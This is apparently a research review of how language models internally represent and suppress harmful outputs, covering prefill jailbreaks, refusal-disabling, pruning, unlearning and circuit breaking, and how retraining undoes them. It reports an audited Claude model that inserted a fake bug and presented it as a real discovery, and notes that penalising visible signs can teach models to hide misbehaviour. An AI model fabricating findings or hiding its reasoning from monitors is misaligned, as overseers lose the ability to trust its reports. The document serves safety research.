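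This result comes from one prompt in one model, and the timing of the refusal was sensitive to small changes. With a slightly different puzzle, Haiku was very likely to refuse right after restating the request, before giving any specifics.

### Recognising harm without stopping

Haiku eventually acted on what it had recognised, but models often don't. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) placed the opening of a harmful answer in a model's response and checked whether the model refused within the next 50 tokens. An opening of 25 tokens cut refusal rates from about 100 per cent to below 10 per cent on one standard set of requests. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its refusal rate fell below 25 per cent when the opening was 100 tokens long.

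They then found a simple way to bring refusals back. Chat software inserts a short marker before each of the assistant's replies, and safety training teaches models to refuse just after it. When the researchers inserted the marker again in the middle of a harmful answer, models often refused. After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3 per cent of requests on any of four test sets without the extra marker, and 79 to 94 per cent with it. With the marker, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95 per cent.

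A probe that read the activations at the inserted marker did even better, detecting at least 99.7 per cent of the harmful answers in the same Gemma test. It wrongly flagged only 0.4 per cent of a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words, so it was not just reacting to those words.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models detect when they are writing something harmful, but that this information is inaccessible during ordinary generation. The results could also mean that the model assesses harm only when it reaches the marker, where it has learned to decide whether to refuse and can draw on all the text so far. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations at the marker separated harmful from harmless answers better as the answers grew longer, while activations at the last ordinary token separated them worse. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can recognise harm in its response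 when something triggers an assessment, but weaker evidence that it recognises the harm as it writes.

*HARC* comes closer to showing that a model recognizes harm while writing, because the harm signal that returned during jailbroken answers came from ordinary tokens of the response. The researchers defined that signal as the average activation over the first 32 tokens of harmful answers minus the average for harmless ones, so it could partly reflect the answer's subject rather than a judgement about it.

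The proposed remedy is to train the connection that seems to be missing. For a harmful prompt, the training penalty is

penalty = max(0, m − h) + max(0, m − r)

where h measures how closely the activation at the end of the instruction aligns with the harmfulness direction, r measures the same for the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, and m is a target. Suppose m is 0.5. A jailbreak that leaves h at 0.6 but pushes r down to 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.4, all of it for the missing refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the penalty applies when either signal is positive. A matching penalty covers the response, so that harm the model notices only while writing can still lead to a refusal.

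This training made jailbreaks less successful and also made the models refuse fewer harmless requests. It included direct practice at refusing, so the coupling may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the result supports part of the self-correction argument, since the models became safer by making better use of their representation of harm. It also means that in the original models, recognising harm often did not work as a safeguard.

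Both remedies have a timing problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may let out a few harmful tokens before it stops the response. In their jailbreak tests, they checked every 25 tokens and counted an attack as successful only if no check caught it. By that measure, the success rate of attacks on Gemma fell from over 50 per cent to 2 per cent, but the measure doesn't count any harmful text the model wrote before a check stopped it.

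### Objections that a model keeps to itself

Models can also suppress an objection. When researchers made Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose an option it had rejected, it usually argued for that option even though "BUT" appeared in its lens readings. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, it ended its turn without arguing in 11 per cent of cases. In one other case, it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences.

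By contrast, Claude nearly always corrected itself or stopped when the forced opening contained a factual error or gave someone an implausible preference, such as a cost-of-living campaigner who wants higher food prices. It argued for the wrong option only 3 per cent of the time. Words such as "false" and "although" appeared in the lens for these errors too. However, "BUT" was much stronger when the opening went against Claude's own preference.

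Claude can act on an internal objection but doesn't always. In this experiment, its silence may have been appropriate, because the choices had no obviously correct answer and an assistant that pressed its preferences on users would be worse. Silence would be dangerous if the objection were that a plan would hurt someone.

In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as Claude changed course and "fake" as it planned the edit. "Fake" persisted while Claude wavered between the fabrication and another honest attempt. Claude apparently represented what was wrong with the plan, but this wasn't enough to make it drop the plan.

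When a model was told not to think about a subject, the words "damn" and "fail" appeared. These are weaker evidence that it monitors itself, since they may be a response to the instruction. One could test this by checking whether the words disappear when the model succeeds, but the model almost never succeeded in the version of the test that Gurnee and colleagues used. Even if the words do register a failure, the model didn't correct it, because the forbidden subject was still present.

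A training experiment gives better evidence that unspoken thoughts can improve behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during various tasks and trained it to write a reflection based on ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions. In 27 cases, an agent had fabricated a software bug, and the model had to summarise its progress. Scores ranged from 0 (openly admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), and the average fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in the lens readings. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words, the trained model's score rose to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25.

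Here the unspoken content served as a safeguard, but it consisted of thoughts about honesty, not a draft of a lie. A developer could encourage such thoughts without accepting drafts of lies.

### Drafting an answer in order to check it

The best case for harmful drafts is that they could help a model recognise harm it would otherwise miss. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a summary of the answer they would naturally give, check it against safety rules, and then answer or decline, a method they call "Answer-Then-Check". Clever wording can hide the harm in a request, but the harm usually becomes obvious once someone tries to answer it. HARC's finding that models may register harm only while responding supports this reasoning.

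The training set had about 80,000 examples. For the harmful requests, the drafts summarised answers from a model without safety training. Training on these examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's average rate of safe responses from 50 to 90 per cent across plain harmful requests and seven kinds of jailbreak. The trained model also wrongly refused fewer harmless requests in a standard test.

Two comparisons suggest how much the drafting contributed:

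- A version of Qwen2.5 7B trained on 63,000 draft-and-check examples gave safe responses 75 per cent of the time. A version trained on 262,000 ordinary examples from the same source managed 65 per cent.
- On two jailbreaks, draft-and-check training gave 93 per cent safe responses. The researchers' own version of an OpenAI method, in which the model reasons about safety rules without drafting an answer first, gave 90 per cent.

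Drafting therefore seems to help, but most of the benefit may come from reasoning about safety at all.

The drafts were often harmful. Their average safety score was 0.79, where 1 is completely safe, and only 0.62 for plain harmful requests. Cao and colleagues then added reinforcement learning that rewarded safe drafts as well as safe answers. The drafts' average score rose to 0.995, and the rate of safe responses rose from 90 to 99 per cent.

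The safest model thus hardly ever wrote a harmful draft, which is evidence that a model doesn't have to draft something harmful to catch it. But the extra training may have improved the answers in other ways, and the score doesn't show what the safer drafts contained. If they were typically plans to decline, the model had already detected the harm before drafting, and there was little left for the check to catch.

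### Unsafe reasoning before a safe answer

Many reasoning models write harmful material before a refusal without being specially trained to. In *Falcon-H1R*, Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026) at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi measured this in the institute's own 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They gave it 81,970 prompts from safety tests and used an automatic classifier, Llama Guard 3, to judge its reasoning traces and answers separately. The classifier rated 92.6 per cent of the traces and 98.2 per cent of the answers as safe.

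The developers call this gap a natural result of deliberation. In their view, the model has to consider how someone could misuse the information before it can decide to refuse, and the classifier flags that reasoning. One of their results is consistent with this view. When the classifier rated each trace together with its answer, it marked 98.2 per cent of the pairs as safe, almost exactly the same as for the answers alone. A passage that looks harmful by itself may look reasonable when it leads to a refusal. But the classifier may also have given the trace little weight because the ending was safe. The developers' interpretation depends on how many of the flagged traces explained a danger and how many gave usable instructions, which Chaabane and colleagues do not report.

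Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) call the same pattern a "leak" in *Chain of Risk*. They ran about 41,000 prompts through each of 15 reasoning models and scored every trace and answer on 20 safety principles, from 1 for no concern to 5 for a severe violation. In a leak, the trace scores at least 4 on some principle, but the answer scores below 4 on all of them. When only the answer reaches 4, they call it an "escape".

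On average, traces scored worse than answers in all 15 models, but the gaps were tiny, from 0.0017 to 0.0278 points. The gaps are small partly because averaging over principles and prompts can hide a few serious cases. If a trace scores 5 on one principle and 1 on the other 19, its average is only 1.2. If one prompt in a hundred produced such a trace and everything else scored 1, the overall gap would be 0.002 points.

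The leak rate is a better guide to how common those cases were. It ranged from 0.02 to 3.05 per cent, and half the models were at 0.24 per cent or less. In six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, leaks were less common than escapes, in which a harmless-looking trace precedes a harmful answer. The self-correction argument does not apply to escapes.

Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates in *Beyond Safe Answers*, which tested a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on a set of harmful requests. The last column of the table gives the proportion of each row's answers that were unsafe.

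| Reasoning | Safe answer | Unsafe answer | Unsafe answers as a share of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 21.4% | 1.3% | 6% |
| Unsafe | 25.2% | 52.1% | 67% |

A quarter of all responses combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer, whereas the same model's leak rate in *Chain of Risk* was 0.84 per cent. The difference is probably because *Chain of Risk* used ordinary conversations as well as harmful requests as prompts, and counted only severe violations.

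The table also shows that unsafe reasoning was usually not a step towards refusing in the DeepSeek model, since two-thirds of unsafe traces led to unsafe answers. *ReasoningShield* (2025) likewise describes unsafe reasoning as making an unsafe answer more likely, and attributes the exceptions to the model's ability to reflect. For Falcon-H1R, however, the classifier flagged 7.4 per cent of traces and only 1.8 per cent of answers, so at least three-quarters of the flagged traces came before an answer that it rated as safe. The developers' explanation is plausible for Falcon-H1R but would describe the DeepSeek model poorly.

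These comparisons depend on judges that are less reliable for reasoning than for answers. Yun and colleagues had five people label 100 responses and compared six automatic judges with those labels. All six did worse on the reasoning traces. Llama Guard, the kind of classifier that judged Falcon-H1R, correctly classified 86 per cent of answers and 80 per cent of traces. Errors at that rate could account for some of Falcon-H1R's 5.6-point gap, although the classifier's accuracy may differ on that model's traces.

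### Whether the harmful reasoning helps

A classifier can rate two traces as equally harmful even when one contributes much more to a refusal than the other. Suppose a user asks how to poison someone. One model writes that answering could help kill a person and that it should decline. Another works through doses and ways to avoid detection, then declines. Li and colleagues describe a trace of the second kind from GLM-Z1-9B, a small open model. The practical details did not help justify the refusal, because the purpose of the question was clear from the start.

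If harmful reasoning helped models refuse, reducing it should make their answers less safe. Li and colleagues steered the activations of three small models away from the average for unsafe examples, but only for the safety principles that the current prompt seemed to involve. On 2,000 new prompts, the number of unsafe reasoning traces fell by 29 to 77 per cent, and the number of unsafe answers fell by 17 to 44 per cent. The steering may have improved the answers directly, so this doesn't show that the harmful reasoning was making them less safe. But it does show that these models didn't need the removed reasoning to answer safely.

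### Who can read the draft

Much of the disagreement over these traces comes from different assumptions about who will see them. Li and colleagues argue that a refusal no longer contains the risk if the trace is visible, logged or passed to other software. Chaabane and colleagues regard the harmful material as part of legitimate reasoning, but advise organisations to think carefully before showing it to users. Neither position implies that publishing a trace full of instructions for poisoning someone would be safe.

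If users can read the trace, it is part of the output. Instructions that appear there are as useful to an attacker as instructions in the answer, and the refusal comes too late, as it did after Haiku's first sentence. If the company reliably hides the trace, the refusal can keep the harmful draft from reaching users. The same model could therefore fail in one product and make only a tolerable internal error in another. This was a practical concern in 2025, when *ReasoningShield* noted that almost all reasoning models showed users their full traces.

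A person using a hosted model can't read its activations, so a harmful word in a middle layer reveals nothing to them. But if the company releases the weights, anyone who runs the model can read its traces and apply a lens to its activations.

Cao and colleagues suggest either filtering out a harmful draft before the user sees the response or training the model to write drafts that are safe to show. Filtering takes little effort, but the model still reads the draft as it writes its answer. That could matter because models tend to continue harmful text once it has begun. Draft-and-check models resist this tendency to some extent, since their training gives them practice at rejecting a draft. When the researchers tried to force such a model straight into the drafting stage, its average rate of safe responses fell only from 96 to 93 per cent.

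Yun and colleagues instead train models by a weakest-link rule, in which a response is only as safe as its less safe part:

joint safety = the lower of the reasoning score and the answer score

Under the weakest-link rule, reasoning that scores 2 out of 5 and an answer that scores 5 get a joint score of 2. OpenAI's reward for safe completions would depend only on the answer. The weakest-link rule makes sense for a product that displays its reasoning. In a product that hides it, the rule could also penalise a model for describing a danger to explain why it should refuse, unless the judge can distinguish that from a harmful draft. The six judges that Yun and colleagues tested disagreed with people on 15 to 37 per cent of traces.

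## Whether harmful computation can be removed, and at what cost

Someone who calls a suppressed harmful computation a defect should be able to say what repairing it would involve. After an ideal repair, the assistant that refuses to write a password-stealing email would be unable to write it even if an attacker disabled its refusals, and retraining would not easily bring the ability back. The assistant would still recognise such emails, explain to staff why they are dangerous, and do its other work as well as before.

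Removing harmful computation can also remove useful knowledge, because an assistant needs much of the same knowledge to teach staff about phishing as to write a phishing email. Researchers have tried to remove harmful computation at several points, from the training data to the finished weights, and what the model loses depends on where they intervene.

### Finding the weights that produce harmful answers

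In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Hadas Orgad and colleagues tried to remove the ability to give harmful answers by pruning, which means setting selected weights to zero. They disabled each model's refusals, collected its answers to 412 harmful requests, and gave every weight a score:

score = weight × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the training penalty for the harmful answer rises as the weight increases. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the answer's probability, so a higher penalty means a less likely answer. Setting a weight to zero changes the penalty by roughly the score with its sign reversed. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so removing it would raise the penalty by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer about 10 per cent less likely. A negative score therefore means that the weight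 makes the harmful answer more likely, and a positive score means the opposite.

Many of the weights that help a model write a phishing email also help it write any other email. The researchers therefore scored the weights again on 412 ordinary instructions and answers, this time ignoring the sign, because a weight with a large effect on ordinary work in either direction is worth keeping. They pruned the weights that ranked near the top for harmful answers but not for ordinary ones. These made up about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of each model's parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model.

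### How much harm the pruning removed

Orgad and colleagues scored answers from 0 (a refusal or harmless reply) to 1 (a specific, fully compliant harmful reply). In their hardest test, they disabled the model's refusals and supplied the opening of a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.67 before pruning and 0.35 after. The pruned versions of Qwen2.5 14B and 32B scored 0.13 and 0.46. With refusals disabled, pruned models often produced nonsense, such as a single letter repeated.

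The reductions were larger on requests from the collection that the researchers had used to choose which weights to prune. Among settings that lowered the score on a trivia test by no more than 10 percentage points, the best cut the harm score on these requests by 92 to 97 per cent. The figures from the other collection better indicate how well pruning would work against an attacker with new requests. In Llama, pruning cut the harm score on that collection by about half.

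The next table gives harm scores before and after pruning under three other attacks.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in ten languages with a role-play instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant complies | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Retraining on harmless instructions | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

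Pruning was less effective for Llama than for the other models when the attack used invented exchanges. With 16 of them, the pruned version scored 0.245 and the unpruned version 0.218, so pruning gave no protection.

The choice of weights clearly mattered. When the researchers pruned random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model, the harm scores did not change. But pruning cannot isolate every ability. When they used the same method to target factual knowledge, the models lost the ability to answer trivia questions and to give harmful answers roughly in proportion.

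Pruning weights that researchers had identified using only malware requests also reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. The researchers had first removed any request that belonged to both the category they pruned and the one they tested, so overlapping examples don't explain this result. Different kinds of harmful answer seem to depend partly on shared weights.

The weights that produce harmful answers are spread through much of the model, whereas the refusal weights are concentrated in fewer layers. Removing the refusal weights from five to seven consecutive layers disabled refusals about as well as removing them everywhere. To reproduce the full effect on harmful answers, the researchers had to prune across half of Llama's layers, and in the two Qwen models, pruning across half of the layers was not enough. An attacker with access to the weights can therefore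 disable refusals by changing fewer layers than a developer would need to change to remove the harmful mechanism.

Llama's results also have the same form as the counterfactual test for suppression, with harm scores in place of chances. On plain requests, the intact model scored 0.03 (p₀), the model without its safeguards scored 0.67 (p₁), and the model with both its safeguards and the harmful weights removed scored 0.35 (p₂). But the model may use those weights only once it has started to write a harmful answer. The experiment therefore shows that the weights contribute to harmful answers when refusal fails, but not whether they were producing anything harmful while the model refused.

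### What the pruned models could still do

The pruned models kept much of their ability to explain and recognise harm. The researchers asked them to explain why requests were harmful, and another model graded the explanations from 1 to 5. After pruning, Llama's average score fell from 4.6 to 4.2 and Qwen2.5 14B's fell from 5.0 to 3.9. When asked whether requests were harmful, pruned Llama answered yes for all the harmful ones and pruned Qwen answered yes for 90 per cent of them. These results fit the evidence that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal, and are also evidence that the ability to write harmful answers is partly separate from both.

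But the researchers got these results only by supplying the opening words of each reply. Without them, pruned Llama refused every request for an explanation, up from 50 per cent before pruning, and pruned Qwen refused 99 per cent, up from 1 per cent. Pruned Llama also became worse at recognising harmless requests, calling 32 per cent of them harmful, up from 2 per cent. So the understanding remained in the weights, but a company that asked the pruned assistant to teach staff about phishing would mostly get refusals.

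The pruning had little effect on general ability. Both Llama and Qwen2.5 14B lost about four percentage points on trivia, and the largest drop across the test suite was in following instructions. Pruning did much more harm on harmless subjects close to ones the models had learned to refuse. Llama refused 2.3 per cent of ordinary questions about personal finance before pruning and 70.1 per cent after. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the 14B model now apologised first in 73 per cent of cases and the 32B model in 46 per cent.

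Orgad and colleagues interpret this as a sign that some of the pruned weights normally suppress refusal. If so, part of the "harmful mechanism" is a tendency to answer questions on sensitive subjects, which also makes an assistant useful on them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models gave fewer harmful answers even when they could not refuse.

### What retraining restored

After pruning the models, the researchers trained them on 30 harmful examples, and the models largely regained the ability to give harmful answers. The researchers conclude that pruning had disrupted how the models produce such answers but left much of the underlying knowledge intact.

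The recovery was incomplete. A second model rated how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions, and the pruned and retrained models gave more answers that looked harmful but contained little of use. One answer named and described a tool for generating fake reviews but included none of the technical detail that the unpruned model supplied. Still, retraining on 30 examples is very easy. Pruning might be a reasonable extra safeguard for a company that keeps its weights private, but it would do little to protect a model that anyone can download and retrain.

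Pruning the weights for harmful answers only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment, the spread of misbehaviour from one subject to others. Pruning a different set of weights, chosen from examples of bad advice, reduced it substantially. A developer who fixed either harmful answers or emergent misalignment would therefore still have to check for the other. An earlier abstract of the same research, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, proposed that emergent misalignment occurs because harmful abilities are compressed into a few weights. The later paper, which reports these pruning results, is more cautious about that explanation.

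### Safety training changes the mechanism it suppresses

A common view is that safety training puts a gate in front of a harmful mechanism without changing the mechanism. One reason to believe this is shallow alignment, in which training mainly changes the first few words of a response. If safety training only added a gate, pruning should work equally well at every stage of training once researchers have removed the gate.

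Orgad and colleagues could check this with OLMo-3-7B because its developers published copies from successive stages of training. They disabled refusals, supplied harmful openings, and looked for the largest reduction in harm that lowered trivia scores by no more than 10 points. The reduction was 38.5 per cent in the model trained only on example responses. It was 94.1 per cent after a further stage that trained the model to favour better responses over worse ones, and 95.6 per cent after reinforcement learning. In Mistral 7B, which had been trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, the reduction was only 39.7 per cent.

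So later training had made the harmful mechanism much easier to separate from the rest of the model, which counts against the view that safety training only hides harmful computation. But it had not weakened the mechanism. Before pruning, the three OLMo versions scored 0.60, 0.64 and 0.62 for harm in the same test. Training seems to have reorganised the ability to give harmful answers but left nearly all of it in place.

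The cause of this pattern is less certain, because each later version had also had more training of every kind. The researchers say a controlled experiment would be needed to isolate what produced the change. Separability also varied with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, where the harmful mechanism was inseparable at 1.5 billion parameters and most separable at 14 and 32 billion.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

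If retraining can recover whatever a model once learned, a developer could try to keep the model from learning harmful material at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect terms. This removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A less strict version used a classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the list would have removed. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the total computation.

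The team then retrained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject, over as many as 10,000 steps. The models were more than ten times as resistant to this retraining as models with earlier safeguards added after pretraining. The team found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues expect the shortage of good data to be the real obstacle to retraining, since someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. The dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make and covered only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. They also caution that the models were small, had no training as assistants, and mostly answered multiple-choice questions.

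Filtering the training data also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it readily, so an assistant that can search the web could regain much of what its developer had left out. None of the tested models withstood retraining combined with supplied passages.

Filtering pretraining data may work less well for bad behaviour than for facts. In studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, safety-trained models that had been pretrained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on it. They suspect that rudeness, or a willingness to help with something harmful, does not depend on precise knowledge from a few documents, so removing documents can't prevent it. Some exposure to abuse may even help a model learn to avoid it, which would support the self-correction argument.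 Similarly, an assistant trained without any text about phishing might write poor phishing emails but also fail to recognise good ones.

Filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents can reduce the loss. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering made learning medicine about 7,000 times less compute-efficient, and the effect grew with scale. The researchers found that filtering did not harm alignment. But few people would want a general assistant that knew no medicine, so removing a subject this way can also make a model less useful.

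Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous material but confines it to parameters that the developer can delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) did this during pretraining by controlling which parameters the training examples could change. In a test with biology articles from Wikipedia, this method removed the target knowledge with less damage to the model's other knowledge than filtering did. The resulting model also resisted harmful retraining, though the method makes training less efficient. A company could keep the full model for trusted biologists and release the version with those parameters deleted.

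Moving knowledge that a model already has is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried this in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their many sub-networks, or experts. It trained new experts to take over hazardous knowledge, then deleted them. The remaining parameters still accounted for 30.5 to 36.6 points on a test of hazardous biology, which a separate clean-up step then removed. Used without the deletion, the clean-up suppressed answers to the test but didn't affect the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Deleting the experts removed that knowledge too. This deeper removal may be worth the loss in a released model, though it would be the worse option for a student of ordinary biology.

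### Unlearning and rerouting

Unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned something. The results so far are poor. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that researchers restored most of one unlearned model's hazardous abilities by training it on as few as 10 unrelated examples. They concluded that current unlearning is little more robust than ordinary safety training, because both mainly obscure knowledge. According to the survey, one reason unlearning is so easily undone is that a standard method leaves the weights at a point where a small change greatly alters the model's behaviour.

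Researchers have therefore begun to test unlearning by trying to reverse it. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses two such tests. One trains the model on 10 examples of what it was supposed to forget. The other trains it on 1,000 examples of material it was supposed to keep, to see whether the lost behaviour returns even when the model is shown no examples of it.

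*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) tries to make relearning difficult. Inside a perceptron, many units pass on a signal only when their input is high enough. If the input is far below that level, a small change to the weights before the unit has almost no effect on the output, so training barely changes those weights. The method runs trial relearning, finds the units that the relearning switches on, and pushes their inputs far below the level needed to pass on a signal. It does this only to selected units because doing it indiscriminately could damage ordinary abilities.

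Rerouting changes the activations that harmful text produces. The best-known version, circuit breaking, trains a model to keep its usual activations on harmless text while making its activations on harmful text perpendicular to the original ones. If a harmful passage used to produce the activation (2, 1), training might move it to (−1, 2). These are perpendicular because the products of their matching entries sum to zero: 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. A later layer that relied on the old direction would therefore receive no signal along it.

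*HARC* compared circuit breaking with RepBend and its own method, HARC. Like circuit breaking, RepBend redirects harmful activations. HARC instead leaves the model's recognition of harm in place and ties it more closely to refusal. The table shows the average success rate of four jailbreaks against each model and the share of harmless requests each model refused in a standard test.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, successful attacks | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless requests refused | Qwen2.5 7B, successful attacks | Qwen2.5 7B, harmless requests refused |
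|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Circuit breaking | 12.0% | 11.3% | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Circuit breaking worked well on Llama but barely helped Qwen. RepBend stopped nearly all the attacks on Qwen by producing a model that also refused everything in the harmless test and scored close to zero on following instructions. The method that kept the model's representation of harm did best overall, although its developers ran the comparison.

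Someone who has the model's weights can quickly undo any of these changes. About 160 harmful examples were enough to undo HARC. Its developers attribute this to the same narrowness that protects the model's other abilities, and they think methods that change activations more broadly are harder to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they retrained models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. But it did stop models from using dangerous passages supplied in the prompt, which filtering could not do, so the two methods work better together than alone.

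### Training what a model would say on reflection

A developer might leave the harmful computation in place and try to change what the model thinks about before it acts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes one way to do this, counterfactual reflection training, which made Claude Haiku 4.5 more honest about fabricated software bugs. The method relies on the idea that a model's silent reasoning uses representations of things it could say. If so, changing what the model would say when asked to reflect should also change how it reasons when it isn't asked.

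Gurnee and colleagues interrupted the model partway through each of 10,000 tasks and asked it to reflect, with prompts such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get good reflections, they gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution and asked it to apply the relevant ones to the task in its own words. They then removed the principles from the examples and trained the model only on the text of the reflections, so nothing in the training rewarded or corrected what it did in the tasks.

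The trained model also did better in a test of 100 role-plays. In each, the instructions had the model play a professional with a hidden dishonest aim, such as a legal assistant who should exaggerate risks to bring in higher fees. A user then asked an innocent question. An answer scored 1 if it promoted the hidden aim, 0.5 if it neither promoted nor revealed it, and 0 if the model refused to go along and told the user. Training reduced the average score from 0.38 to 0.05.

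As in the test with fabricated bugs, the researchers then removed the directions for words about ethics and reflection. Removing these directions might make any model less honest, so the comparison with the untrained model is important.

| Test | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, directions removed | Trained, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on fabricated bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
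| Role-plays with a hidden aim | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the reports on bugs, removing the directions shrank the trained model's advantage from 0.18 to 0.03, so the new thoughts accounted for nearly all of the improvement. In the role-plays, removing them made both models worse and shrank the advantage only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of that improvement must have come from something else. Gurnee and colleagues suggest concepts outside their list, or changes that the lens could not detect.

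Words such as "honestly" in the readings would be weak evidence by themselves, since the model had just trained on thousands of passages about honesty. The removal experiment connects those words to better behaviour, at least in one of the two tests. Neither test shows whether dishonest drafts became rarer inside the model, because this kind of training adds objections to a bad plan without directly removing it.

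### Counting internal signs as defects

It might seem simpler to treat each bad sign in the activations as a defect and train the model to produce fewer of them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried something close to this. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give bad advice on one subject, such as finance, and wanted to stop it from becoming malicious on others. They first identified internal features that could both cause and reverse the wider misbehaviour. During training, they then penalised the model whenever one of those features moved in the harmful direction:

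penalty = (increase over the original model)²

If a feature had a strength of 1.0 in the original model and rose to 1.5, the penalty would be 0.25. If it fell to 0.8, there would be no penalty. For features that protect the model, the penalty applies to decreases instead.

At one strength of the penalty, emergent misalignment fell by an average of 93 per cent across six subjects. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the model became about 4 per cent worse at the narrow task it was meant to learn. By these figures, training against internal features can reduce emergent misalignment substantially with little loss of coherence or task performance.

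The protection weakened with longer training. The misbehaviour came back even though the penalty still applied, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence that it now used other features or layers. A developer who watched only the penalised features could have believed the model was still safe.

Penalising visible signs of bad thoughts can teach a model to hide them. *BLOCK-EM* shows a milder problem, because the misbehaviour was still plain in the model's answers. Both are reasons to be careful with a score such as the number of harmful words that a lens finds behind a refusal. The Jacobian lens leaves most of an activation unexplained, so a harmful computation could continue where the lens can't detect it.

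A lower score could also mean that the model had become worse at detecting danger. Post-trained Claude produced "WARNING" when given text about a Tylenol overdose, and a crude penalty on alarming words would discourage this. *BLOCK-EM* avoided part of this problem by checking that each feature could cause misbehaviour before penalising it. No one has run this check on the words that DANGERLENS counted, which came from models whose refusals were almost perfect.

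Developers can use readings of a model's internal computation to decide which models to examine more closely, provided they don't use the readings in training. If they do train a model to lower a reading, they need a separate test of whether the underlying computation has changed. One option is to train a copy of the model on harmful examples and check whether it takes more training than before to make it produce harmful output.
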